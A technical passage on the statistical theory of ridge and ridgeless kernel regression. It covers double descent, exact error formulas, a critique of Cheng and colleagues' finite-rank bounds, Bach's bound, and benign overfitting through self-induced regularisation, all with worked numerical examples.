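Both lower bounds equal nσ² at p = n. At n = 100 they are 8.2σ² for p = 90 and 9.1σ² for p = 110, compared with exact values of 10σ² and 11.1σ² for normal features. The theorem requires an invertible feature covariance, a noise variance of at least σ² at every input, and a matrix X that has full rank with probability one. Holzmüller shows that polynomial kernels, random Fourier features and random deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh all meet these conditions when the inputs have a probability density, so a better choice of features cannot remove the peak.

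The theorem does not cover problems where inputs can repeat, as the strings of signs in the ten-feature example do, because X can then lose rank. It also does not rule out a small ridgeless error for a kernel with infinitely many features, because the lower bound goes to zero as p goes to infinity with n fixed.

The peak can also occur without label noise. If the model leaves out some of the features that determine the labels, those features act as additional noise. Belkin and colleagues show that, in the normal model, this replaces σ² with σ² plus the squared length of the omitted coefficients. They also find an infinite error near p = n in a noise-free model that fits a function on a circle with randomly chosen waves. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends that model to noisy labels and derives exact risk formulas for it.

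As p grows, the error of such models can fall, rise to a peak near p = n and fall again. This curve has been called double descent since 2019, but the peak was known much earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits early theoretical results to Opper and colleagues and the first such curves on real data to Duin. The peak also appears when n changes and p stays the same. Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalization Error of Generalized Linear Models in High Dimensions* that more data can at first raise the error of a model with too little regularisation. With 100 normal features, going from 50 to 90 samples raises the variance from 1.02σ² to 10σ².

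### The bias that remains when p exceeds n

Above p = n the variance falls as p grows, but a bias appears that shrinking the ridge cannot remove. The training inputs span only n of the p dimensions of feature space. The smallest-norm solution lies within that span, so from noiseless labels it recovers the part of b* inside the span and sets the rest to zero. For normal features the span is randomly oriented and captures a fraction n/p of the squared length of b* on average, so the bias is r²(1 − n/p). With 200 features and 100 samples, the solution misses half the signal on average, even without noise.

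Hastie and colleagues prove that for large n and p the ridgeless excess risk approaches

σ² (p/n)/(1 − p/n) for p below n, and r²(1 − n/p) + σ²/(p/n − 1) for p above n.

Independent features with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments are enough; they need not be normal. The variance falls as p grows because smaller coefficients can fit the noise when there are more columns.

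Take r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a signal four times as strong as the noise. Ridgeless regression then beats predicting zero when p/n is below 0.8 or above 4/3. Above p = n, its error is lowest at p/n = 2, where it is 0.75. Beyond that, the bias grows faster than the variance shrinks, so the error rises towards 1. With a very large number of features, the variance in this model is negligible, but the fit is hardly better than predicting zero.

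### Does a smaller ridge mean a smaller error?

Cheng and colleagues present their finite-rank bounds as matching the intuition that "a smaller ridge yields a smaller test error". Whether the intuition is correct depends on the noise. Keep the identity covariance and average over all directions of b*. Zhu and Lu's formula for the error at a given X then splits into one term for each of the p eigenvalues of XᵀX/n:

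((r²/p) λ² + (σ²/n) s)/(s + λ)².

Without noise, only the λ² term remains. For each positive eigenvalue s, this term decreases steadily to zero with λ, so a smaller ridge always reduces the error. If p ≤ n and X has full rank, the error goes to zero. If p > n, then p − n of the eigenvalues are zero. Each of these contributes r²/p at every λ, and together they make up the bias r²(1 − n/p).

With noise, the slope of each term in λ has the same sign as λr²/p − σ²/n. The error therefore falls as λ rises from zero, reaches its minimum at

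λ = σ²p/(n r²),

and rises afterwards. The minimum is at the same λ for every positive eigenvalue, and therefore for every X. Hastie and colleagues find the same optimal ridge in the limit of large n and p. The table applies their limiting formulas to r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| p/n | Ridgeless excess risk | Best λ | Excess risk at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
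| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.225 | 0.351 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.25 | 0.390 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.275 | 0.427 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.640 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 2.5 | 0.921 |

The best ridge removes the peak completely. Far from p = n on either side it makes little difference.

When p is at most n, the average over directions of b* is unnecessary. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proved in *Ridge Regression* that for any fixed X of rank p and any fixed target, some positive ridge gives a smaller expected error in the coefficients than least squares. Their argument compares slopes at λ = 0. The bias grows like λ² near zero, so its slope there is zero. The variance has slope −(2σ²/n) Σ 1/s_i², which is negative whenever there is noise, and very steep if some eigenvalue is small. A small enough ridge therefore removes more variance than it adds bias. In the present notation, the error keeps falling at least until λ = σ²/(n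 a²), where a is the largest coefficient of the target, in absolute value, along any eigenvector of XᵀX. The same comparison of slopes works for the excess risk under any invertible feature covariance.

In the ten-feature example the gain is tiny. If we again treat the sample covariance as exact, the excess risk is

(0.1 (10λ)² + 0.0025)/(1 + 10λ)².

The true error is lowest at λ = 0.0025 (from 10λ = 0.0025/0.1 = 0.025), where it is 0.0025/1.025 = 0.00244, compared with 0.00250 at zero ridge. Any λ between zero and about 0.005 gives a lower error than zero ridge, but by at most 2.4 per cent. Random variation in the sample covariance matters nearly as much. For ten normal features, the exact formula gives a ridgeless error of 0.00253. So for this example the intuition that Cheng and colleagues describe is correct down to λ = 0.0025, and below that it is wrong by an amount too small to matter.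 Bach's high-probability theorem applies only to λ above about 0.067 at this sample size, so it does not cover the best ridge or values near it.

Hoerl and Kennard's theorem shows that some positive ridge improves on least squares, but finding it requires knowing the target. They note that the best value moves towards zero as the true coefficients grow, so no single positive ridge improves on least squares for every target. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, warn that a ridge chosen in practice need not be one of those that improve on least squares. Methods that choose the ridge from the data can do better. Casella (1980), in *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation*, describes methods of this kind by Strawderman and Thisted whose risk is never higher than that of least squares, whatever the target. Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out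 cross-validation, which predicts each training label from a fit to the others, performs as well as the best ridge in the limit of large n and p.

The best ridge can be zero or negative when features have unequal variances and the target lies mainly along those with large variance. The earlier result for p above n doesn't cover this case because it assumed a target with no preferred direction.

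## How does a finite number of features give a bound that tightens as the ridge shrinks?

Least squares usually has a finite error when there are fewer features than samples, so a proof that keeps the data's contribution to the curvature should give a finite bound at λ = 0. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues proved such a bound for kernels with p nonzero eigenvalues, where p is less than the number of samples n. They start from an exact formula for the excess risk, in which λ can be set to zero.

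### An exact formula for the error

Write the fitted function as f̂ = Σ_k θ̂_k φ_k, using the p orthonormal component functions as coordinates. Let Φ be the n × p matrix of values φ_k(x_i), and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues μ_1, …, μ_p. The target is

f* = Σ_{k≤p} θ_k φ_k + θ_{>p} φ_{>p},

where φ_{>p} has mean square one and is orthogonal to every φ_k. The finite rank error is then θ_{>p}², which is zero if the target lies in the RKHS.

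The randomness of the training inputs enters through a matrix and a vector. The fluctuation matrix

Δ = ΦᵀΦ/n − I

measures how far the component functions are from being orthonormal on the sample. (Cheng and colleagues write Ψ for the transpose of Φ, so their version is ΨΨᵀ/n − I.) The vector η has entries η_k = (1/n) Σ_i φ_k(x_i) φ_{>p}(x_i), which measure how far φ_{>p} is from being orthogonal to each φ_k on the sample. Both have mean zero and shrink as n grows.

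In these coordinates the training objective is (1/n)‖Φθ̂ − y‖² + λ θ̂ᵀΛ⁻¹θ̂. Setting its derivative to zero gives

θ̂ = BΦᵀy/n, with B = (I + Δ + λΛ⁻¹)⁻¹.

The labels are the sum of Φθ, the values of θ_{>p}φ_{>p} at the training inputs, and the noise ε. So Φᵀy/n equals (I + Δ)θ + θ_{>p}η + Φᵀε/n. Replacing I + Δ by B⁻¹ − λΛ⁻¹ gives the error in the coefficients:

θ̂ − θ = −B(λΛ⁻¹θ − θ_{>p}η) + BΦᵀε/n.

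Because the component functions are orthonormal, the mean square of f̂ − f* is the squared length of this vector plus θ_{>p}². Averaging over the noise gives

excess risk = θ_{>p}² + ‖B(λΛ⁻¹θ − θ_{>p}η)‖² + (σ²/n) Tr[B²(I + Δ)],

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The last term is the variance and the other two make up the bias. Cheng and colleagues reach the same formula by a longer route through the n × n kernel matrix. It is exact for any λ > 0, any n and p, and any particular set of training inputs.

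### What remains at zero ridge

If I + Δ is invertible, B tends to (I + Δ)⁻¹ as λ goes to zero, and

ridgeless excess risk = θ_{>p}² (1 + ‖(I + Δ)⁻¹η‖²) + (σ²/n) Tr[(I + Δ)⁻¹].

The kernel eigenvalues have disappeared along with λ, as one should expect of least squares, because multiplying a feature by ten divides its coefficient by ten and leaves the predictions unchanged. Even an eigenvalue μ_k of one millionth does not make the error large at λ = 0. The error can be large only if the target has a large part that the features cannot represent or if I + Δ has an eigenvalue close to zero, and I + Δ depends only on how well the sample represents the input distribution.

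A short argument already gives an upper bound on the variance. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of I + Δ. Adding λΛ⁻¹ to I + Δ can only make the trace in the variance smaller, so

variance ≤ σ²p/(ns) for every λ ≥ 0.

In the ten-feature example, s is typically about 0.8, so the variance is below 0.0031 for every value of the ridge parameter. The true variance at zero ridge is about 0.0025.

Bach measures functions in the RKHS norm, which corresponds to coordinates θ_k/√μ_k. The matrix to invert is then Λ^{1/2}(I + Δ)Λ^{1/2} + λI, which mixes the sampling noise with the kernel eigenvalues. If a proof uses only λI to keep this matrix's eigenvalues away from zero, it has no positive lower bound on them at λ = 0. Cheng and colleagues name the choice of basis as their main technical difference from earlier work, and they attribute Bach's sample size condition to the need to keep the fluctuation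 below λ.

The 1/λ in Bach's condition comes from replacing A(λ) by its upper bound R²/λ. A proof in either basis can avoid that step, and the orthonormal basis makes it unnecessary. The need to keep fluctuations below λ doesn't quite explain the condition, because fluctuations shrink like 1/√n and keeping them that small would take a sample of order 1/λ², whereas Bach needs only (1/λ) log(1/λ).

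### Expanding the inverse

To get upper and lower bounds that agree, Cheng and colleagues need a closer approximation to B. Let P be the diagonal matrix with entries μ_k/(μ_k + λ), the factors by which ridge regression would shrink each coefficient if the sample were perfectly representative. Then B⁻¹ = P⁻¹ + Δ. The Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − …, gives

B = P − PΔP + PΔPΔP − …

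Let δ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of Δ. No entry of P exceeds one, so the series converges whenever δ < 1, at zero ridge as much as at any other. If δ is below ½, stopping after PΔP leaves an error of less than 2δ² in B. With this approximation the variance is

(σ²/n) Σ_k μ_k²/(μ_k + λ)²,

up to a relative error of order δ when λ is small. The bias has a similar approximation,

θ_{>p}² + Σ_k (λθ_k − θ_{>p}η_kμ_k)²/(μ_k + λ)².

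In the ten-feature example, P is the identity at λ = 0, and the trace in the variance is 10 − Tr Δ + Tr Δ² − …. Every squared sign is one, so the diagonal of Δ is zero and Tr Δ = 0. Tr Δ² is the sum of 90 squared off-diagonal entries that average 1/1000 each, giving 0.09. The ridgeless variance is therefore about 0.0025 × 1.009 = 0.00252, and the later terms barely change it.

### The bounds as stated

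The theorem assumes that each φ_k(x), and φ_{>p}(x) as well, is sub-Gaussian with constant G. This means that large values are about as rare as for a normal variable of size G. Any bounded function qualifies. Write ℓ for √(log n / n) and f_p for the representable part of the target, Σ_{k≤p} θ_k φ_k. For n "sufficiently large", with probability at least 1 − 2/n,

bias ≤ θ_{>p}² + λ‖f_p‖² + (¼ E f*(x)² + 2λ‖f_p‖²) ℓ + C₁ℓ²,

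variance ≤ (σ²p/n)(1 + ℓ + 12ℓ²).

The accompanying lower bounds are

bias ≥ θ_{>p}² + λ²μ_p/(μ_p + λ)² ‖f_p‖² − (¼ E f*(x)² + 2λ²/(μ_1 + λ) ‖f_p‖²) ℓ − C₁ℓ²,

variance ≥ (μ_p/(μ_p + λ))² (σ²p/n)(1 − ℓ) − 12(σ²p/n)ℓ².

A separate calculation shows that, as λ goes to zero, the bias differs from θ_{>p}² by at most θ_{>p}²(ℓ² + 6ℓ³), and the variance is within a factor 1 ± (ℓ + 12ℓ²) of σ²p/n. The upper and lower bounds therefore converge as n grows.

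The lower bound on the bias needs a correction when the eigenvalues are unequal. Its proof assumes that μ_k/(μ_k + λ)² is smallest at k = p, but for small λ it is smallest at k = 1. For example, with two features, μ_1 = 1, μ_2 = 0.01, target φ_1 and λ = 0.01, the true bias tends to (0.01/1.01)², or about 0.0001, as n grows, while the printed lower bound tends to 0.0025. Replacing the faulty term with λ² Σθ_k²/(μ_1 + λ)² corrects the bound. The mistake has no effect at λ = 0, where the exact formula shows that the bias is at least θ_{>p}².

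The upper bound on the bias has a different blemish. For a target inside the RKHS, Cheng and colleagues simplify it to

bias ≤ λ‖f*‖² (1 + 2ℓ) + C₁ℓ².

At λ = 0 this leaves C₁ log n / n, although the exact formula gives a bias of zero. The leftover comes from the constant, which must exceed

8(λr√p + ½|θ_{>p}|)² + (5/2) E f*(x)²,

where r is the largest value of |θ_k|/μ_k. The term with E f*(x)² covers remainders that arise only when part of the target lies outside the RKHS. Repeating the calculation without them gives 8λ²r²p in place of C₁, and the bound then goes to zero with λ. The expression also shows that C₁ depends on λ, contrary to the main theorem's description of it, but this matters only for large ridges.

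### Comparison with Bach's bound

Bach's variance bound is a multiple of σ²R²/(λn), and the finite-rank bound replaces R²/λ with p. Bach's bound also needs a factor of 1 + 2 log n to match the finite-rank bound's failure probability of 2/n, so it falls like log n / n instead of 1/n. The finite-rank bound reduces the leading constant on the bias from 4 to 1.

The table gives the values of both for the ten-feature example, where ‖f*‖² = 1, σ²p/n = 0.0025, ℓ = 0.083 and r = 1. The column for all printed terms uses the smallest C₁ that the theorem allows. Bach's values assume a failure probability of 0.05. At λ = 0.01 and below, 1000 samples are too few for Bach's theorem to apply.

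| λ | Leading terms, λ‖f*‖² + σ²p/n | All printed terms | Approximate true excess risk | Bach's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.127 | 0.026 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.016 | 0.0029 | 1.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.0035 | 0.0058 | 0.0025 | 16.8 |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0046 | 0.0025 | infinite |

At λ = 0, the separate limiting bound has no C₁ term and gives 0.0029. The leading terms alone differ from the true error there only by the one per cent found with the Neumann series.

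Replacing R²/λ with p limits the bound to kernels of finite rank. Bach's bound does not depend on p and still applies when p is infinite, as it is for the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The finite-rank bound also grows in proportion to p, even if most of the eigenvalues are far below λ and contribute almost nothing to the fit. Cheng and colleagues note that Σ_k μ_k²/(μ_k + λ)² can replace p, which tightens the bound when λ is positive, but this sum equals p at λ = 0.

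### How large is "sufficiently large"?

The numbers in the table are not yet guarantees for 1000 samples. The appendix gives the condition behind the theorem as

n > exp(576 G⁴(p + 1)).

For random signs, G = 1, so ten features would require more than 10^2751 samples. Even a single feature with the smallest possible G, 1/√2, would require about 10^125. The stated condition in the variance theorem is milder, quadratic in p, but the proof uses the same lemma and so requires the exponential condition.

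The requirement is so extreme because the lemma requires δ ≤ √(log n / n), and the right-hand side doesn't depend on p. For well-behaved features δ is close to 2√(p/n), so the inequality can hold only if log n is around 4p or more. In the ten-feature example δ is a little under 0.2, more than twice √(log n / n). Cheng and colleagues point out that allowing δ to shrink slightly more slowly with n reduces the required n to a polynomial in p.

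Two further steps in the lemma need repair. First, the deviation it allows gives a failure probability of 2/n^(1/12), not 2/n, and 2/n^(1/12) exceeds one at n = 1000. Allowing a larger deviation restores 2/n but worsens ℓ by a constant factor. Second, the lemma applies the constant G to every combination of the features whose squared weights sum to one, but the theorem assumes G only for each feature separately. If the features are dependent, the constant for a combination can be larger by a factor of √p. These problems don't affect the conclusion that the error stays finite at zero ridge, which needs only that I + Δ has no eigenvalue near zero.

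Earlier work had already established this with a realistic sample size. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, proved a bound for every λ ≥ 0. At λ = 0 it needs

n > 6 A(0)(log p + t)

for a failure probability of 3e^(−t). Here A(0) is the largest value of Σ_k φ_k(x)² over inputs x, the λ = 0 case of the quantity A(λ) from the operator proofs. For a representable target, the excess risk of least squares is then at most

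σ²(p + 2√(pt) + 2t)/(n(1 − d)),

where d is an explicit bound on the relative error of the sample covariance. In the ten-feature example A(0) = 10, and 384 samples are enough for 95 per cent confidence. With 1000 samples d is 0.55 and the bound is 0.017. That is seven times the true error, but well below the 0.1 of always predicting zero. The example therefore has a proved, non-vacuous guarantee at zero ridge, and it covers the randomness in the noise as well as in the inputs.

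So Cheng and colleagues overlook at least this result when they claim that comparable results fail for some values of the ridge parameter. They add the exact formula, the lower bounds, and leading terms with correct constants. Hsu and colleagues lose a factor of 1/(1 − d) and give no lower bound.

### Does a falling bound mean a falling error?

The upper bound of Cheng and colleagues decreases steadily as λ falls to zero, and they list this among its advantages over earlier bounds. The decrease comes entirely from the bias, because the variance bound is σ²p/n at every λ. This is the largest value that the leading term of the variance, (σ²/n) Σ_k μ_k²/(μ_k + λ)², can take. The actual variance rises towards this value as the ridge shrinks, so the error can rise while the bound falls. By Hoerl and Kennard's theorem, this happens close to zero ridge whenever there is noise and the target is representable.

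Putting the λ-dependent variance back does not by itself correct the picture. In the ten-feature example the leading terms become

λ + 0.0025/(1 + 10λ)²,

which is still lowest at λ = 0. The remaining distortion lies in the bias term. The true bias is about 0.1(10λ)² for small λ, so it is negligible near zero, whereas the bound λ‖f*‖² grows in proportion to λ from the start. If both sums stay in their exact form, multiplied by the theorem's factors 1 + 2ℓ and 1 + ℓ, the resulting expression is lowest at λ = 0.0023. The true error is lowest at 0.0025. A faithful version of the bound therefore recommends a small positive ridge, and the preference for zero ridge comes from rounding both terms up.

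The experiments in the same paper do not use zero ridge either. Cheng and colleagues suggest λ = σ²/n there, to balance bias and variance. This is the right value in Gaussian process regression when the kernel is the correct prior covariance, which would mean θ_k² = μ_k on average. The ten-feature target has θ_k² = 0.01 and μ_k = 0.1, so its best ridge is 10σ²/n.

### The experiments

The 2023 experiments use two small kernels. The first is a truncated neural tangent kernel on points spread uniformly around a circle. A neural tangent kernel describes how a very wide neural network learns under gradient descent. Here its component functions are a constant and pairs of sines and cosines. The truncation keeps seven of them, whose eigenvalues sum to 0.479 out of a total of 0.5. The eigenvalues are 0.101, which occurs once, and 0.125, 0.056 and 0.0077, which each occur twice. The target is a single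 cosine. The second kernel is a weighted sum of products of Legendre polynomials, with weights proportional to 1/(k + 1)² for degree k, and its target is x².

In both cases the noise variance is 0.05 and n runs from 10 to 200. Cheng and colleagues repeated each setting on ten random samples and plotted the median and quartiles of the error. Above about n = 100, the measured error and the upper and lower bounds converge.

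Cheng and colleagues plotted these curves without the theorem's residual terms, which contain C₁ and C₂, and they acknowledge that the remaining expressions fail to enclose the error at small n. They also computed the sums over eigenvalues exactly instead of using the theorem's simpler expressions, so the faulty lower bound on the bias does not affect these plots. The agreement supports the exact formula and its leading terms but does not test the full bounds, which require vastly more data.

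The comparison with Bach's bound is even weaker, because the formula that Cheng and colleagues give for their own curve, λ‖f*‖²(1 + 2ℓ), omits the variance as well as the residual terms. For the circle kernel, ‖f*‖² = 4. With λ = 0.001 and 25 samples, the formula gives 0.0069, while the variance alone is about 0.013, so it is not an upper bound on the error. It also goes to zero as λ does, which no bound on the error of a noisy fit can do. Adding σ²p/n would raise the curve to about 0.02 but leave it far below Bach's bound, so their ranking would not change.

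Both targets lie in the span of the features, so the experiments never include a finite rank error, even though the treatment of that error is one of the paper's stated improvements.

### Approaching as many features as samples

The theorem requires p < n, but its proof stops working well before p reaches n. For independent features and large samples, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives δ = 2√(p/n) + p/n, so δ is below ½ only when p is less than about 5 per cent of n, and below one only when p is less than about 17 per cent of n.

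When p exceeds 17 per cent of n, the largest eigenvalue of I + Δ passes 2 and the Neumann series diverges at λ = 0. The error is still small at that point. The variance depends on the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, so a large eigenvalue does not increase it. The smallest eigenvalue, s, is about 0.34, and the simple bound σ²p/(ns) still holds. This bound is finite for all p < n but becomes loose. At p = n/2 it gives 5.8σ², while the true variance is about σ².

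The leading term σ²p/n, by contrast, is too small. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that for any feature distribution and any estimator, the worst expected excess risk over all linear targets is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1). At p = n/2 this lower bound is about σ², twice the leading term. For p much smaller than n, Mourtada also proves an upper bound of (1 + o(1))σ²p/n for least squares, where o(1) goes to zero with p/n, provided that inputs rarely fall close to any one hyperplane in feature space.

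The condition matters because a bound on the average error must include even the rarest samples. In the ten-feature example, two of the ten signs can agree, or disagree, in all 1000 training strings. The sample then does not determine their individual coefficients, and a target whose two coefficients differ enough makes the error arbitrarily large. The worst-case average error is therefore infinite, although the chance of such a sample is about 10^(−299). High-probability bounds like those of Cheng and colleagues exclude such samples.

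Cheng and colleagues give no result at p = n. They expect that their exact formula, combined with estimates of how often random matrices have very small eigenvalues, would prove that the variance diverges there. Above p = n the formula still holds for positive λ, but I + Δ has at least p − n zero eigenvalues, so δ is at least one. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, a follow-up by Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), treats p larger than a constant multiple of n and works with the n × n kernel matrix instead. The smallest eigenvalue of that matrix depends on how fast the μ_k decrease, so the kernel eigenvalues matter again even at zero ridge. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues also find that independent features can behave differently from merely uncorrelated ones.

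### Frozen networks and random features

The theorem applies, for example, to refitting the last layer of a network whose other layers are frozen. The kernel is then the inner product of the p-dimensional feature vectors from the frozen layers, and the μ_k are the eigenvalues of the features' second-moment matrix.

Suppose a network supplies 512 features and the new task has 10,000 labelled examples. Then σ²p/n is 0.051σ², and the exact formula for normal features gives 0.054σ². At zero ridge, rescaling the features or mixing them by an invertible linear map leaves the predictions unchanged, so their eigenvalues, however uneven, do not affect the error. What the features cannot express does affect it. If the size of the unrepresentable part is unrelated to the size of the features, then ‖η‖² averages p/n and

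ridgeless excess risk ≈ θ_{>p}² + (σ² + θ_{>p}²) p/n.

The part of the target that the features cannot represent therefore counts twice, as a minimum error and as extra label noise. Changing the ridge cannot lower that minimum, but freezing fewer layers or choosing a different network can.

The theory assumes that the features are fixed before the training inputs are drawn. It does not cover a last layer refitted on the data that trained the rest of the network, because those features depend on the sample. It also requires more examples than features (n > p). Cheng and colleagues mention few-shot learning, in which a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples, as an application, but the theorem does not apply when there are hundreds of features and a few dozen examples.

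The theory applies in the same way to random feature models, which approximate a kernel by p randomly chosen functions, such as cosines with random frequencies, or use a network whose hidden layers keep their random initial weights. Once the functions are drawn, the kernel has finite rank, and the theorem applies to that draw. Adding features lowers θ_{>p}² if the new functions help express the target, but it raises the factor p/n. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier random feature bounds by Rudi and colleagues require λ to depend on n and do not include lower bounds, whereas their own bounds allow any fixed ridge.

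They also suggest handling infinite-rank kernels by truncation, keeping the p largest eigenvalues and discarding the rest. At a positive ridge, this changes little if the discarded eigenvalues sum to much less than nλ. At λ = 0, truncating to p below n turns an interpolating fit into least squares. The finite-rank bound therefore does not carry over to ridgeless regression with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel, where the discarded eigenvalues determine how the fit interpolates the noise.

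## How can small eigenvalues do the work of a ridge when none is set?

When p exceeds n and ridgeless regression interpolates noisy labels, how much harm this does depends largely on the small kernel eigenvalues, which the finite-rank bounds leave out. Many small eigenvalues of similar size together add nearly the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, as a ridge would. Barzilai and Shamir call this effect self-induced regularisation.

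### Splitting the kernel matrix

Choose a number k below n and split the kernel matrix into two parts,

K = K_{≤k} + K_{>k},

where K_{≤k} contains the components with the k largest eigenvalues and K_{>k} contains the rest. Write T_k = Σ_{j>k} μ_j for the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

The i-th diagonal entry of K_{>k} is Σ_{j>k} μ_j φ_j(x_i)², which averages T_k. An off-diagonal entry involves two independent inputs, and because the components are orthonormal, its mean square is Σ_{j>k} μ_j². If the tail consists of 10,000 equal eigenvalues, the diagonal entries are therefore about 100 times as large as the others. When the off-diagonal entries are small enough to ignore, K_{>k} is close to T_k times the identity, and the ridge fit becomes

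f̂(x) ≈ k_xᵀ(K_{≤k} + n(λ + T_k/n)I)⁻¹y.

The tail has added T_k/n to the ridge. At λ = 0 this amount is all that remains, and it is positive.

The vector k_x also splits in two, and so does the fitted function. The function's first part is a smooth fit from ordinary ridge regression on k features with ridge λ + T_k/n. Its second part is the sum of a_i K_{>k}(x, x_i) over the n training inputs. At λ = 0, the i-th term is a narrow spike at x_i, close to zero at most other inputs. Its height at x_i equals the residual from the first part, so the full fit passes through the labels.

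Small off-diagonal entries alone do not guarantee this picture, because each row has n − 1 of them and they can add up. Two measures of how evenly the tail is spread, both called effective ranks, describe when they stay harmless:

r_k = T_k/μ_{k+1}  and  R_k = T_k²/Σ_{j>k} μ_j².

If the tail has m equal eigenvalues, r_k and R_k both equal m. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². For μ_j = 1/j², the tail sum is about 1/k, r_k is about k, and R_k is about 3k. A fast-decaying tail therefore counts as few directions even though it has infinitely many eigenvalues.

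### The variance of an interpolating fit

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this idea into upper and lower bounds on the ridgeless error. They assume that the components φ_j(x) are independent of one another, have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian. Under these assumptions, except with a probability that is exponentially small in n, all eigenvalues of K_{>k} lie between

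T_k/c − c n μ_{k+1}  and  c(T_k + n μ_{k+1})

for some constant c. Once r_k is a large enough multiple of n, the terms with μ_{k+1} are minor and every eigenvalue of K_{>k} equals T_k up to a constant factor.

The variance follows from a calculation for each component. Let z_j be the vector of values φ_j(x_1), …, φ_j(x_n), whose squared length is about n. A ridgeless fit to the noise vector ε has coefficient μ_j z_jᵀK⁻¹ε on φ_j, so

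variance = σ² Σ_j μ_j² z_jᵀK⁻²z_j.

For j > k, the eigenvalues of K are at least of order T_k, so the j-th term is at most of order σ²μ_j² n/T_k². The sum of these terms is therefore at most of order σ²n/R_k.

For j up to k, that estimate would be far too large, since μ_j may greatly exceed T_k/n. But K itself contains the matrix μ_j z_j z_jᵀ, which limits how much noise the component can absorb. Let M be K without that matrix. A standard identity for inverses then gives

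μ_j² z_jᵀK⁻²z_j = μ_j² z_jᵀM⁻²z_j/(1 + μ_j z_jᵀM⁻¹z_j)² ≤ z_jᵀM⁻²z_j/(z_jᵀM⁻¹z_j)².

If M is about T_k times the identity, the last expression is (n/T_k²)/(n/T_k)² = 1/n. Each of the k large components therefore adds σ²/n to the variance, as in least squares, whatever its eigenvalue.

The theorem chooses k as the smallest number for which r_k ≥ bn, and calls it k*. The constants b, c and c₁ depend only on how heavy the tails of the components are. If k* is below n/c₁, then with probability at least 1 − δ

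excess risk ≤ c μ_1‖f*‖² max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

where σ² in the upper bound stands for the sub-Gaussian size of the noise. The expected excess risk is also at least

(σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

so the variance bound has the right order. If k* is n/c₁ or more, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c, and the fit cannot reduce the noise by more than a constant factor. The condition on r_k therefore marks a real boundary, unlike the lower limits on λ in the operator proofs.

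For the error to be small, the tail eigenvalues must decay slowly enough to have a large effective rank, but the sum of all eigenvalues must be small compared with nμ_1, or the self-induced ridge will shrink the signal as well. For a fixed kernel with eigenvalues k^(−α) log^(−β)(k+1), Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, where the eigenvalues decay barely fast enough for their sum to be finite.

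Even then, the variance terms shrink slowly. With β = 2, T_k is about 1/log k and r_k is about k log k, so k* is of order n/log n. Both variance terms fall like 1/log n, so going from a thousand samples to a million only halves them.

Overfitting can be benign for a wider range of eigenvalue decays when the kernel changes with n. Suppose there are p_n eigenvalues, each the sum of an exponentially decaying term and a small constant ε_n. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p_n grows faster than n and ε_n p_n is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If ε_n p_n were exponentially small, so many of the decaying eigenvalues would exceed the self-induced ridge that k* would be of order n.

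### One large eigenvalue and 10,000 small ones

In a larger version of the ten-feature example, each input is a string of 10,001 independent signs. The first sign has eigenvalue 1 and each of the others has eigenvalue 0.0001, so the small eigenvalues also sum to 1. There are 100 samples and the noise variance is 0.25. The target is φ_1, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

Every diagonal entry of K_{>1} is 1, and the off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.01 in size. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of K_{>1} lie between about 0.81 and 1.21. The tail therefore acts like a ridge of about 1/100 = 0.01.

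Ridgeless regression multiplies the first coefficient by about 1/1.01, which gives a bias of 0.0001. Noise in that coefficient contributes 0.0025 to the variance, as it would in a regression on one feature. The rest of the variance comes from the spikes, through which a typical training residual of 0.5 moves the prediction at a new input by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. A hundred such effects with random signs add up to about 0.05, whose square is another 0.0025. The total excess risk is about 0.005, even though the fit reproduces all 100 noisy labels exactly.

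Both effective ranks of the tail are 10,000, so the formula σ²(k/n + n/R_k) with k = 1 gives 0.0025 + 0.0025. In the next table, the small eigenvalues still sum to 1 and only their number changes. The last column adds σ²/n to the earlier exact variance for normal features.

| Number of small eigenvalues | Eigenvalues of K_{>1} | σ²(1/n + n/R_1) | Approximate true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
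| 1,000 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 100,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.0028 | 0.0027 |

T_1/n is 0.01 in every row, so it does not determine the variance by itself. With only 200 small eigenvalues, the matrix K_{>1} is far from a multiple of the identity, and at about 100 the familiar peak returns. Ridge regression on the first sign alone, with λ = 0.01, has an excess risk of about 0.0025. The interpolating fit with 10,000 small eigenvalues has twice that, because it must also fit the noise.

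A self-induced ridge can also be too strong. If each small eigenvalue were 0.01, their sum would be 100 and the added ridge would be 1. This would shrink the first coefficient by half, giving a bias of 0.25. Any positive λ would shrink the coefficient further.

### Adding an explicit ridge

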